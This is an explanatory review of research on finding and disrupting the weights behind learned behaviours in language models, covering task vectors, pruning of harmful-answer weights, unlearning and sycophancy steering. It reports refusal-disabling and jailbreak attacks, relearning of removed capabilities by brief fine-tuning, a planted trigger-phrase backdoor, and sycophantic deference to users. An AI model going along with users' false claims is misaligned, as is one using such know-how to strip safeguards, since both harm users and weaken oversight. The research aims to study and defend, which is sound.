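# Locating and disrupting the parameters that carry learned behaviours within and between AI models

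## What it means to locate a behaviour in a model's weights and disrupt it

A language model is a neural network that predicts what text should follow the text it is given. It does this by arithmetic on a very large collection of stored numbers called weights, or parameters, most of which are arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. For each input, the model also computes temporary numbers called activations. A model's behaviours, such as refusing to give harmful answers or favouring one animal over another, come from its weights. Locating a behaviour means finding the part of the weights, or the pattern in what they compute, on which the behaviour depends. Disrupting it means altering that part so that the behaviour stops, ideally without harming the model's other abilities.

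Training lowers a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the model's predictions and the desired ones. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and each training step moves the weights against the gradient. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on a smaller, chosen set of data. The weight update, written ΔW for a single matrix, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. Fine-tuning adds behaviour only through this update, so the update is a natural place to search for that behaviour.

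Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs less of both. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each chosen weight matrix W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update. The layer then computes Wx + BAx for an input x. The shared inner dimension of B and A limits the update's rank, which is the number of independent directions it can act on. For GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288, they found a rank of one or two could be enough. At rank two, B and A together hold about 49,000 numbers, while a full square update would hold 151 million.

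Developers mostly judge a model by its outputs, which works well enough for common faults. But a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations, or only after a secret phrase, may never appear in the outputs they check. Reading activations has the same weakness, because someone must first supply an input that triggers the behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) showed this on a model with a planted trigger phrase. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns in data, separated the activations of triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but not when it contained ten. Researchers can inspect the weights without knowing the phrase.

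### Weights, directions and two kinds of smallness

Researchers who report locating a behaviour may mean different things. Some have identified a sparse weight set, a few thousand individual weights among billions. Others have found a weight-space direction, which is a pattern of change across the full list of the model's weights and may change every weight slightly. A few such directions span a subspace. Still others have found a direction in activation space, a pattern that accompanies the behaviour in the temporary numbers computed at some layer. The weights of one layer produce this activation direction and the weights of later layers act on it, but the direction itself is not stored.

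Singular vectors connect the weight update to activations. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how much of one input direction is present in the activations, multiplies that amount by a fixed strength (the singular value), and outputs the result along one output direction. The input and output directions are the singular vectors, and the number of pieces with nonzero strength is the rank. For a weight update, the strongest pieces show where fine-tuning changed the layer's computation most. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the singular vectors of these pieces correspond to newly acquired behaviours. This is an empirical claim, because mathematically they are guaranteed only to be the directions of largest change.

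"Few weights" and "few directions" are different findings, as two 2-by-2 updates show. The first update has 1 in all four entries. Its two rows are equal, so it has rank one, and it turns an activation (x, y) into (x + y, x + y), which depends only on the sum of the inputs. Yet none of its entries is zero, so it is not sparse. The second update is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Only two of its four entries are nonzero, but it passes x and y through separately and has rank two, the highest a 2-by-2 matrix can have.

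The larger the matrix, the more an update's size depends on whether it is measured by rank or by the share of weights changed. In a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, an all-ones update changes all 16.8 million weights but has rank one, whereas the identity changes only one weight in 4,096 but has full rank. An update with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and low-rank. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, studied how to split a matrix into a sparse part plus a low-rank part, and pointed out that the split is not unique when the low-rank part is itself very sparse, since the same entry could belong to either part.

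*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards or preferences over answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. But in the four models whose reinforcement learning update matrices were measured, the average rank exceeded 99% of the maximum. A search for a handful of directions would therefore miss most of such an update.

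Part of that sparsity comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but the 16-bit number format that models commonly use rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) attributes the underlying pattern to a bias in where reinforcement learning makes large changes, which rounding then amplifies. The number of weights counted as changed therefore depends on the numerical precision used.

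### From task vectors to other ways of disrupting

Work on adding and subtracting behaviours in weight space largely starts from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022, published at ICLR 2023). They called the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights a task vector, τ, and edited models by the rule θ_new = θ + λτ, where θ is all the model's weights and λ is a scale they chose on separate validation data. Setting λ = 1 turns the base model into the fine-tuned model, while a negative λ moves the base model in the opposite direction.

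In the best-known experiment from "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic", researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. This reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither measure. In image classifiers, subtracting task vectors cut average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a control task fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Task vectors can also be added to a model, and a model that received two kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models.

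A task vector may involve every weight in the network, so task arithmetic localised a behaviour to a direction in weight space without identifying which weights mattered. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attributed the method's success to what they call weight disentanglement, roughly the condition that different weight-space directions govern the model's output on different tasks. Where that condition fails, subtracting the task vector for one behaviour should damage others.

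Subtraction works well for a direction in weight space. For a sparse set of weights, the usual method is pruning, which sets those weights to zero. Pruning also discards whatever the weights did before fine-tuning, so returning them to their base values does less damage when the base model is available.

Projection removes a direction from a model's activations. If u is a direction of length one and a is an activation vector, projecting out u replaces a with a − (a·u)u, where a·u is the amount of u in a. For example, let a = (3, 1) and let u point along (1, 1). The part of a along u is (2, 2), and removing it leaves (1, −1). The all-ones update from the earlier example maps (3, 1) to (4, 4) but maps (1, −1) to (0, 0), so the projection cancels its effect. The identity update maps (1, −1) to itself, so part of its effect survives. Resetting the two diagonal weights instead erases the identity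 update but leaves half the entries of the all-ones update in place. The right method therefore depends on whether the behaviour is confined to a few weights or to a few directions.

Researchers can also intervene during training. If they apply the projection formula to the gradient at every step, plain gradient descent cannot move the weights along a forbidden direction. A cruder method is to multiply the gradient by a mask of ones and zeros, which freezes the weights whose gradients are multiplied by zero. Mukherjee and colleagues checked their finding by repeating the training with a mask that let only the weights that had changed the first time move. The new models matched or beat the originals on every test the team ran. Swapping the ones and zeros in that mask would freeze only the weights that the original training had changed.

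### What a localisation claim has to survive

Damage to almost any part of a network can hurt performance, so a drop after an intervention proves little without a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen weights or directions of equal number and size. Good controls also match other properties, such as the kind of module the neurons come from. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of small groups of neurons whose removal cripples a model, drew random neurons from the same kind of module and also tested neurons with unusually large weights. It then enlarged the random set until the damage was comparable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that took nearly 10% of all neurons, which conveys the size of the effect better than a significance test would.

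Even a matched control can mislead if the intervention is weak. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined a method that made a 7-billion-weight model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in a text. With the method's original edits, the chosen heads clearly beat random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. The chosen heads now did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but random heads often did just as well. Five of 24 single heads drawn at random were as effective on their own. The successful edit showed that changing those heads could steer the model, but it gave almost no evidence about where truthfulness was located.

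Researchers can also compare the effect of disrupting the located parts with the effect of disrupting parts that matter for something else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. A circuit is the set of components that a task seems to rely on. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers between the attention steps), removing another task's circuit hurt a task nearly as much as removing its own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one search method and 5.4 with another. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

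The behaviour also has to change on examples that weren't used to choose the weights. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, selected five heads in GPT-2 small using 100 copying exercises and tested them on 100 others. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five, and none of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect. The heads clearly mattered, but it is doubtful that they mattered for copying in particular, because their extra effect on copying relative to an arithmetic task was borderline in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274). Accuracy could not have shown this difference, since the model already scored 0% on the arithmetic task and could not do worse.

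A claim to have disrupted a behaviour also implies that the model kept its other abilities. Ilharco and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on toxic text. This cut toxic outputs to 0.0% but pushed perplexity on ordinary text above ten billion, so the toxicity disappeared only because the model could no longer produce language. Separability, the degree to which one can remove a behaviour without losing other abilities, therefore needs a stated limit on the losses. For example, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) scores the removal of a task only while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task.

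Retraining is probably the harshest of these tests. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly lost certain facts and fine-tuned them on some of those facts. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other facts that could not be guessed from the first set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), the model Yi-6B scored 0.03 on the removed material when tested with rephrased questions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). That looks like complete removal, but retraining raised the score to 78.21, within a point of the original. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes recovery even after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data that did not contain the lost content. An intervention that fails this test has blocked access to information that is still in the weights.

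Necessity and sufficiency are different properties, and an experiment usually tests only one of them. A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with two toy circuits. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one repairs the output, and removing only one has no effect. Real models also have this redundancy, with backup attention heads taking over when a researcher disables the usual ones, so a removal experiment can make an important part look dispensable. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows mathematically that, for a single block of a network, the two properties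 depend on different quantities and neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran both tests on an activation direction in Llama 3.3 70B that predicted which of two ways the model would respond. Adding the direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%, and projecting it out cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of equal length had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction is sufficient for the behaviour, but only partial evidence that it is necessary, since some of the behaviour remained. By the standards Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, such a result supports the claim that intervening on the direction changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the direction is *the* mechanism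 or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had established.

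## Harmful answers: a very small set of weights that aligned models depend on

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. This stage, called alignment training, is easy to get around. Certain wordings, or a little retraining on bad examples, will often produce the answer the model would otherwise withhold. Most research has looked at how refusal works and why it fails. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the weights a model needs to write the harmful answer once refusal has failed.

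Their method, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), starts from harmful answers written by a version of the model whose refusals the team has disabled. It scores every weight by its contribution to those answers. It then sets the top-ranked weights to zero, except those that ordinary tasks also need.

### Scoring each weight

The loss in this case is L = −log p(answer | request), which falls as the harmful answer becomes more probable. The score of a weight W is

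I = W × ∂L/∂W,

where ∂L/∂W is the gradient of the loss for that weight. The score estimates what would happen to the loss if W became zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate test for each of several billion weights. A first-order approximation avoids that by treating the loss as a straight line around the weight's current value. Going from W to zero is a change of −W, so the loss changes by about −W × ∂L/∂W, or −I. A single pass forwards and backwards through the network yields the gradients for all the weights at once, and the team averages the scores over its set of harmful answers.

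For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.4 scores −0.2, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.2 and make the harmful answer about 18% less probable. This weight supports the behaviour and is a candidate for pruning. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 scores +0.2. Zeroing it should lower the loss and make the harmful answer more probable, so B-TAP does not prune it.

The two weights differ only in the sign of their scores. Engineers developed this kind of score to shrink networks, and they usually drop the sign because they want to discard weights that matter little in either direction. Dropping it here would be a mistake, because the two weights would tie, and pruning both would leave the loss about where it started. In a February talk on the work, Orgad (2026) said that keeping the sign was also very important in practice for finding the weights specific to harmful content.

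The straight-line assumption is strong. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) studied the same quantity with the opposite sign and proved that if a weight grows by a small fraction ε, the loss changes by about ε × I. Pruning changes the weight by −100%, which is not small. Suppose that in the first example the gradient changes at a rate of −1.6 per unit of W. The next term of the approximation is then ½ × 0.5² × (−1.6) = −0.2, which completely cancels the predicted rise. The scores also treat each weight separately, although B-TAP removes tens of thousands together. They are therefore best used to draw up a shortlist, and the evidence that the listed weights matter has to come from the behaviour of the pruned model.

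### Protecting the weights that ordinary tasks need

A weight can have a high score without being specific to harm. Datta and colleagues used their version of the score on ordinary coding, mathematics and common-sense tasks. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought performance on most of the tests close to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did far less damage. B-TAP prunes five to ten weights per million, so without some safeguard it would probably ruin the model's general performance.

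The safeguard is a second ranking. Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out prompts related to safety. This time they used absolute values, because a weight with a large influence on ordinary tasks deserves protection whichever way the influence runs. They then pruned the set difference

S(p, q) = (top q of the harmful ranking) − (top p of the benign ranking).

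For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen settings were q = 0.004% and p = 0.07%, which put about 320,000 of the model's 8 billion weights on the harmful list and 5.6 million on the protected list. Orgad and colleagues report that pruning roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights was enough. That would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in this model, or 80 to 160 of the 16 million weights in a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns. If that range holds for this model, the method spared at least three quarters of the weights on the harmful list because they were also important for ordinary tasks.

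### What pruning did to the models

The main experiments used the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The team used 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, to score the weights and 100 to choose p and q. It picked the values that kept the most accuracy on trivia questions while holding harmfulness under a fixed threshold. The test requests came from five categories of a separate collection, HEx-PHI: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. A classifier called StrongREJECT rated the answers from 0 to 1. It takes into account whether an answer gives specific and relevant information, so a long but useless answer should score low.

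Orgad and colleagues attacked the models in three main ways: through the input text, by disabling refusals in the weights, and by both together. Under the text attack alone, pruning cut Llama's score on AdvBench requests from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen 14B's from 0.17 to 0.00. The combined attack on HEx-PHI requests was a much harder test. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so by this measure about half of the harmful capability survived. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for the unpruned models on the same requests with only their refusals disabled. Pruning therefore had a large effect on unseen requests in one model and only a partial effect in the other two. On the AdvBench requests used for tuning, the best settings cut scores under the combined attack by 82% to 95% while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points, which suggests that some of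 the benefit does not carry over to new requests.

The team also tested pruning against five other families of attack, with uneven results. Pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 99% in all three models when the attack combined translation into other languages with misleading instructions. After further training on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken refusals, the pruned 32B model still scored 0.153, compared with 0.224 without pruning. Llama was also vulnerable to an attack using very long prompts. At the longest setting, pruning lowered its score from 0.425 to 0.239, but at one intermediate length the pruned model scored slightly worse than the original, at 0.245 compared with 0.218.

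When attacked, a pruned model usually goes back to refusing. If the team has also disabled its refusals, it often produces repeated words or strings of a single character. According to Orgad, this happens only in response to harmful requests. The incoherence also complicates comparisons between models, because Qwen 14B tended to produce gibberish, which scores zero, while the 32B model stayed more fluent and so scored somewhat higher.

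Pruning slightly reduced the models' ordinary abilities. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen 14B, and average accuracy on reasoning and language tests fell by four or five points. Across a wider set of benchmarks, including mathematics and code, instruction following declined the most, largely because the pruned models refused too often.

Benchmarks of this kind can miss damage to harmless topics that are close to harmful ones. The team checked for this with benign questions about personal finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of the benign questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B model now apologised first in 73% of cases. For Llama at least, the pruned weights had also helped the model answer harmless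 questions close to harmful topics.

### Whether it mattered which weights the team removed

As a control, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights that matched the targeted ones in number within each part of the model and were similar in size. Harmfulness and ordinary abilities stayed at their original levels in all three random draws. The number of pruned weights alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of the targeted pruning, but this is an easy test to pass because nearly all the individual weights in a model this large are dispensable.

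In a harder comparison, pruning only the next-ranked group of weights reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top group did. The gap grew with the strength of the attack. It was wide in the Qwen models and modest in Llama, though in Llama pruning the next-ranked weights also did more harm to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but the results show no sharp boundary between the weights that matter and those that don't. The set is small because pruning that few weights was enough to produce the effect.

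Another possibility was that B-TAP could selectively remove any ability, in which case its success with harmful answers would reveal little about them. To test this, the team applied it to factual knowledge, using the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions in place of harmful answers. In all three models, factual accuracy and the capacity for harmful answers fell together, roughly in proportion, at every level of pruning. This is good evidence that whether B-TAP can remove a behaviour separately depends on the behaviour. The comparison is a little lopsided, however, because a harmful answer scores high only if its content is specific and relevant. A model that loses its facts should therefore also get worse at harmful answers, whereas losing the ability to write malware need not make it worse at trivia.

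Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for much of the behaviour, but not that they are sufficient. Keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest leaves no working model, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and other general abilities. Removing the weights also does not show how the intact model uses them, and critics of pruning have argued that a pruned network can give a misleading picture of the original.

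### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

The pruned weights could still be separate groups, some for malware and others for hate speech. To test this, the team scored weights on one category of harm and measured the effect on another. Categories can overlap, since a request for malware that steals personal data is also a request to violate privacy. A judge model therefore labelled every example, the team discarded those that belonged to both, and people checked the result by hand. The team ran a test only where at least 50 examples remained for scoring.

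Pruning the weights found from one type of harm also reduced other types in almost all the pairs tested. In Llama, for example, pruning the weights found from malware requests reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, even under the combined attack. The weight sets also overlapped. Orgad and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights that two sets have in common divided by the number that appear in either. It was substantial between harm types and close to zero between a harm type and trivia questions. Part of that contrast may reflect the form of the answers, since a trivia answer is a few words long and a harmful answer is often a page of instructions. However, the pruned models' good results on coding and other longer tasks count against the idea that the shared weights simply serve long answers. The team also applied B-TAP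 to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, and again found weights shared across domains, but pruning the harmful-answer weights reduced that misbehaviour only occasionally.

The set is sparse but spread through much of the network. The team tested whether pruning only the weights in a limited range of layers would reproduce the full effect. For refusal, a run of five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of the model, was enough. For harmful answers, no short range worked. In Llama, the pruning had to cover half the layers, and pruning the best quarter only lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, even pruning the best half fell well short of the full effect. Locating harmful generation in this sense means listing scattered weights, so researchers have no single site to inspect or guard.

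The list also depends on treating each weight as a unit. In the chat during Orgad's talk, Castillo and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked whether a change of basis would alter the results. Where two matrices in a network multiply each other directly, one can rotate the output of the first and undo the rotation in the second without changing the model's output. This would spread the role of a few important entries across many. A search that ranks individual weights could therefore miss a pattern spread thinly over a whole matrix, like the all-ones update described earlier, even if that pattern carried part of the behaviour. They also asked about changing the weights to something other than zero. Orgad had tried shrinking them partway, with no interesting result, but had not tried reversing or enlarging them.

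### How alignment training changes separability

Orgad and colleagues suspected that alignment training produces the separation by making different kinds of harmful answer depend on a common set of weights, which they call mechanistic compression. To test this, they compared pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text, with aligned versions of the same models. They pruned each model at many settings and recorded how much harmfulness they could remove for a given loss of trivia accuracy.

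Pruning could remove 47.5% of harmfulness from pretrained Llama-3.1-8B under the text attack, and 92.2% from the aligned version, with a loss of at most five points. The pretrained and aligned Qwen models differed much less, at 93.5% and 96.3% for the 14B models and 93.4% and 94.0% for the 32B models. The team suggests that the pretrained Qwen models had already been trained on alignment data, since 40% to 48% of their answers contained refusals or warnings before any pruning. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check the training data, and refusals and warnings are a poor guide by themselves. They appeared in 45% of answers from an early checkpoint of another model, OLMo-3-7B, yet pruning did not separate out its harmfulness well. The difference was that pruning made the Qwen models refuse more often and the OLMo checkpoint less often. Across models, a larger rise in refusals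 after pruning went with a larger fall in harmfulness (a correlation of 0.656).

Pruning might therefore only strengthen refusal, so the team repeated the measurements with refusals disabled. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, had looked fairly separable under the text attack, where pruning reduced harmful answers by 65.5% with a loss of five points of accuracy. With refusals disabled, the reduction fell to 12.2%, while aligned Llama's was still 82.3%.

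OLMo-3-7B can be studied more closely because its developers published its training data and checkpoints from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that Orgad and colleagues achieved while losing at most ten points of trivia accuracy. They disabled refusals only in the last three checkpoints.

| OLMo-3-7B after | Text attack | Text attack, refusals disabled |
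|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

The example answers in supervised fine-tuning included refusals, and most of the separability after this stage disappeared once the team disabled refusals. The next stage was preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. After it, the separation remained even with refusals disabled. An allowance of ten points is generous for a model that answers fewer than half of the trivia questions correctly, but the pattern also holds at five points, where the three figures in the last column become 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%.

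The jump between those two stages is the best evidence that something deeper than refusal changes during alignment, but it doesn't establish the cause. Each checkpoint has had more training of every kind than the one before it, and the first clear improvement came with long-context training, even though the preceding stage had already included some alignment data. In the talk, Orgad called this the shakiest part of the project and said it was very hard to tell the effect of alignment from that of further training. A proper test would train two copies of a model for the same length of time, but use alignment data for only one. The results also varied with model size. Among the aligned Qwen2.5 models, the team could not separate harmful answers at 1.5 billion weights, could do so at 7 billion only with a significant loss of ability, and had the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

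### Producing harmful content and recognising it

A model that can no longer write malware might also have lost the ability to tell that malware is harmful. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for producing harmful answers in Llama and Qwen 14B, then measured four abilities: producing a harmful answer, refusing the request, explaining why the request is harmful, and giving a yes-or-no judgement on whether it is.

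Explanations got somewhat worse. On a five-point scale, a judge model's scores fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen. Llama still recognised every harmful request, but it also labelled 32% of benign requests harmful, up from 2%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% to 90% on harmful requests and from 100% to 88% on benign ones. The paper describes these losses as minimal, which seems to understate the rise in Llama's false alarms. Still, harmful generation fell far more, by over 90% in the same test. Producing harmful content and understanding it evidently depend to a considerable degree on different weights.

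The team could see this only after getting past the models' refusals. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, without writing the harmful content, the pruned Llama refused every time, up from 50% before pruning, and the pruned Qwen refused 99% of the time, up from 1%. Orgad and colleagues suggest that content moderation needs models that understand harm but cannot produce it. Their pruned models retain much of that understanding, but they refuse too often for a moderator to use them in their current form.

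Pruning the weights behind refusal left the models able to write fluent harmful answers, and pruning the weights behind harmful answers left them able to refuse, though they refused too readily. Neurologists call this two-way pattern a double dissociation. They take it as stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a one-way effect, which might arise because one ability is more fragile than the other.

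For other pairs of abilities, pruning the top-ranked weights for one could damage the other, even though the two sets hardly overlapped (Jaccard indices below 0.033). After a heavier form of refusal pruning, the score for Qwen's explanations of harm fell from 5.0 to 2.4. Asked why a request for help with pirating software was harmful, it replied that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. In Llama, the team found no way to remove harm detection alone; trivia accuracy and coherence declined with it.

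### Recovery after retraining

When the team fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers, much of the lost capability returned. Orgad said that adding the text attack restored almost all of it, as measured by StrongREJECT. By the standard that Deeb and Roger apply to unlearning, B-TAP has therefore not erased the knowledge behind harmful answers. Orgad does not present it as an unlearning method or as a defence against attacks.

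The recovered answers were often less useful than their StrongREJECT scores indicated. Asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the unpruned model described its features in detail, while the pruned and retrained one gave a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT still scored the two answers 0.95 and 0.81. The team therefore had a judge model rate how much each answer would help a malicious user, from 1 to 10. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned models had a median rating of 9, and the pruned models received more ratings between 1 and 4.

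It is unknown how long that difference would last. The fine-tuning could change all the weights, including the zeroed ones, and Orgad had not checked whether it restored those weights or used others to produce the behaviour. Earlier work with a different method suggests that it used others, since zeroing the original weights again after fine-tuning did not remove the behaviour a second time. Orgad also expected that more than 30 examples, or better training on them, might restore more of the capability.

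## Sycophancy: one behaviour approached through a weight direction and through pruning

Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe or want. It includes praising poor work, endorsing a user's moral views and dropping a correct answer because the user doubts it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studies factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject as false because the user appears to support it. This behaviour is harder to remove cleanly than malware writing because it resembles something users need, which is for a model to change its answer when someone gives it a good reason. An edit that merely makes the model stubborn therefore doesn't solve the problem.

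Shapira and colleagues searched for a sparse set of weights behind sycophancy. A year earlier, Fierro and Roger (2025) had looked for a weight-space direction in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*.

### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

Fierro and Roger call their method contrastive weight steering. They asked a model simple questions under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) requesting sycophantic answers, and again under one requesting the opposite. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompts so that the copies had to learn the behaviour itself. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the direction is

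d = θ₊ − θ₋,

and, as in task arithmetic, the edited model has weights θ₀ + kd, where θ₀ is the base model and the scale k is positive to add sycophancy or negative to remove it.

The direction is also the difference between two task vectors, since the base weights cancel. A single task vector for sycophancy contains everything the model learned from the sycophantic answers, including their usual length, format and subject matter. The model learns much of the same from the opposite answers. Suppose the two task vectors are (3, 2) and (3, −2), where the first number stands for these shared changes and the second for the trait. Subtracting the first vector alone from the base model would also move the shared part by −3. The contrastive direction is (0, 4), so subtracting it leaves the shared part unchanged. However, any other difference between the two sets of answers would remain in d, for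 example if the sycophantic answers were also longer or warmer.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a baseline for their own technique. Their training answers came from 20 questions, with five system prompts for each side and ten answers per prompt. They removed answers that were incoherent or failed to show the intended behaviour. They trained each copy with LoRA for at most 100 steps. A judge model then scored the edited models' answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. In the subtraction tests, system prompts asked the models to be sycophantic, so the unedited models score high there.

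| Sycophancy score | Llama, adding | Llama, subtracting | Qwen, adding | Qwen, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.6 | 92.1 | 4.4 | 64.7 |
| Activation steering | 63.9 | 53.7 | 90.5 | 10.9 |
| Single task vector | 89.6 | 32.3 | 60.1 | 10.5 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 87.1 | 24.9 | 91.0 | 5.8 |
| Training-free task vector | 94.6 | 14.6 | 89.8 | 3.1 |

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it generates text. Here the vector was the average difference between activations on the two sets of answers. Contrastive weight steering had a stronger effect in all four comparisons, though the margin was narrow when adding sycophancy to Qwen. It also had a stronger effect than the single task vector in three of the four. This gives some support for the subtraction, but the single task vector was trained on a different schedule with five times the learning rate,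 so the two methods differed in more than the subtraction.

The best scale was k = 4 for Llama and k = 10 for Qwen, so the edits were several times larger than the difference between the two fine-tuned copies. Fierro and Roger's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds roughly linearly to such changes.

Side effects varied widely. With the sycophancy direction, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, stayed within half a point of the original in all four cases. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was largely preserved in three of them, but adding the direction to Qwen lowered it from 78.5% to 63.8%. Perin and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they subtracted a hallucination direction from Llama. GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.1% to 0.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%. Fierro and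 Roger had checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could easily miss a failure like this.

### Prompts unlike the training data

The main claim for contrastive weight steering is that it generalises further than activation steering. Fierro and Roger found activation steering surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering again countered the learned deference better than activation steering. More generally, they report that weight steering can partly undo sycophancy introduced by fine-tuning while keeping the task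 gains.

One possible reason is that a weight change can do things a steering vector can't. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the input, whereas a change ΔW to a matrix adds ΔWx, which depends on the input x. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes another difference. Fine-tuning a block of the network alters only its result F(x), which is then added to the block's input x, while steering after the block acts on the sum x + F(x).

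But the advantage may not depend on finding the direction in weight space. In their own method, Perin and colleagues take an ordinary steering vector from the activations and write it into the attention matrices as a rank-one change. This change also usually had a stronger effect than adding the vector to the activations, and kept a better balance between the trait and MMLU accuracy when the team matched the layer and steering strength.

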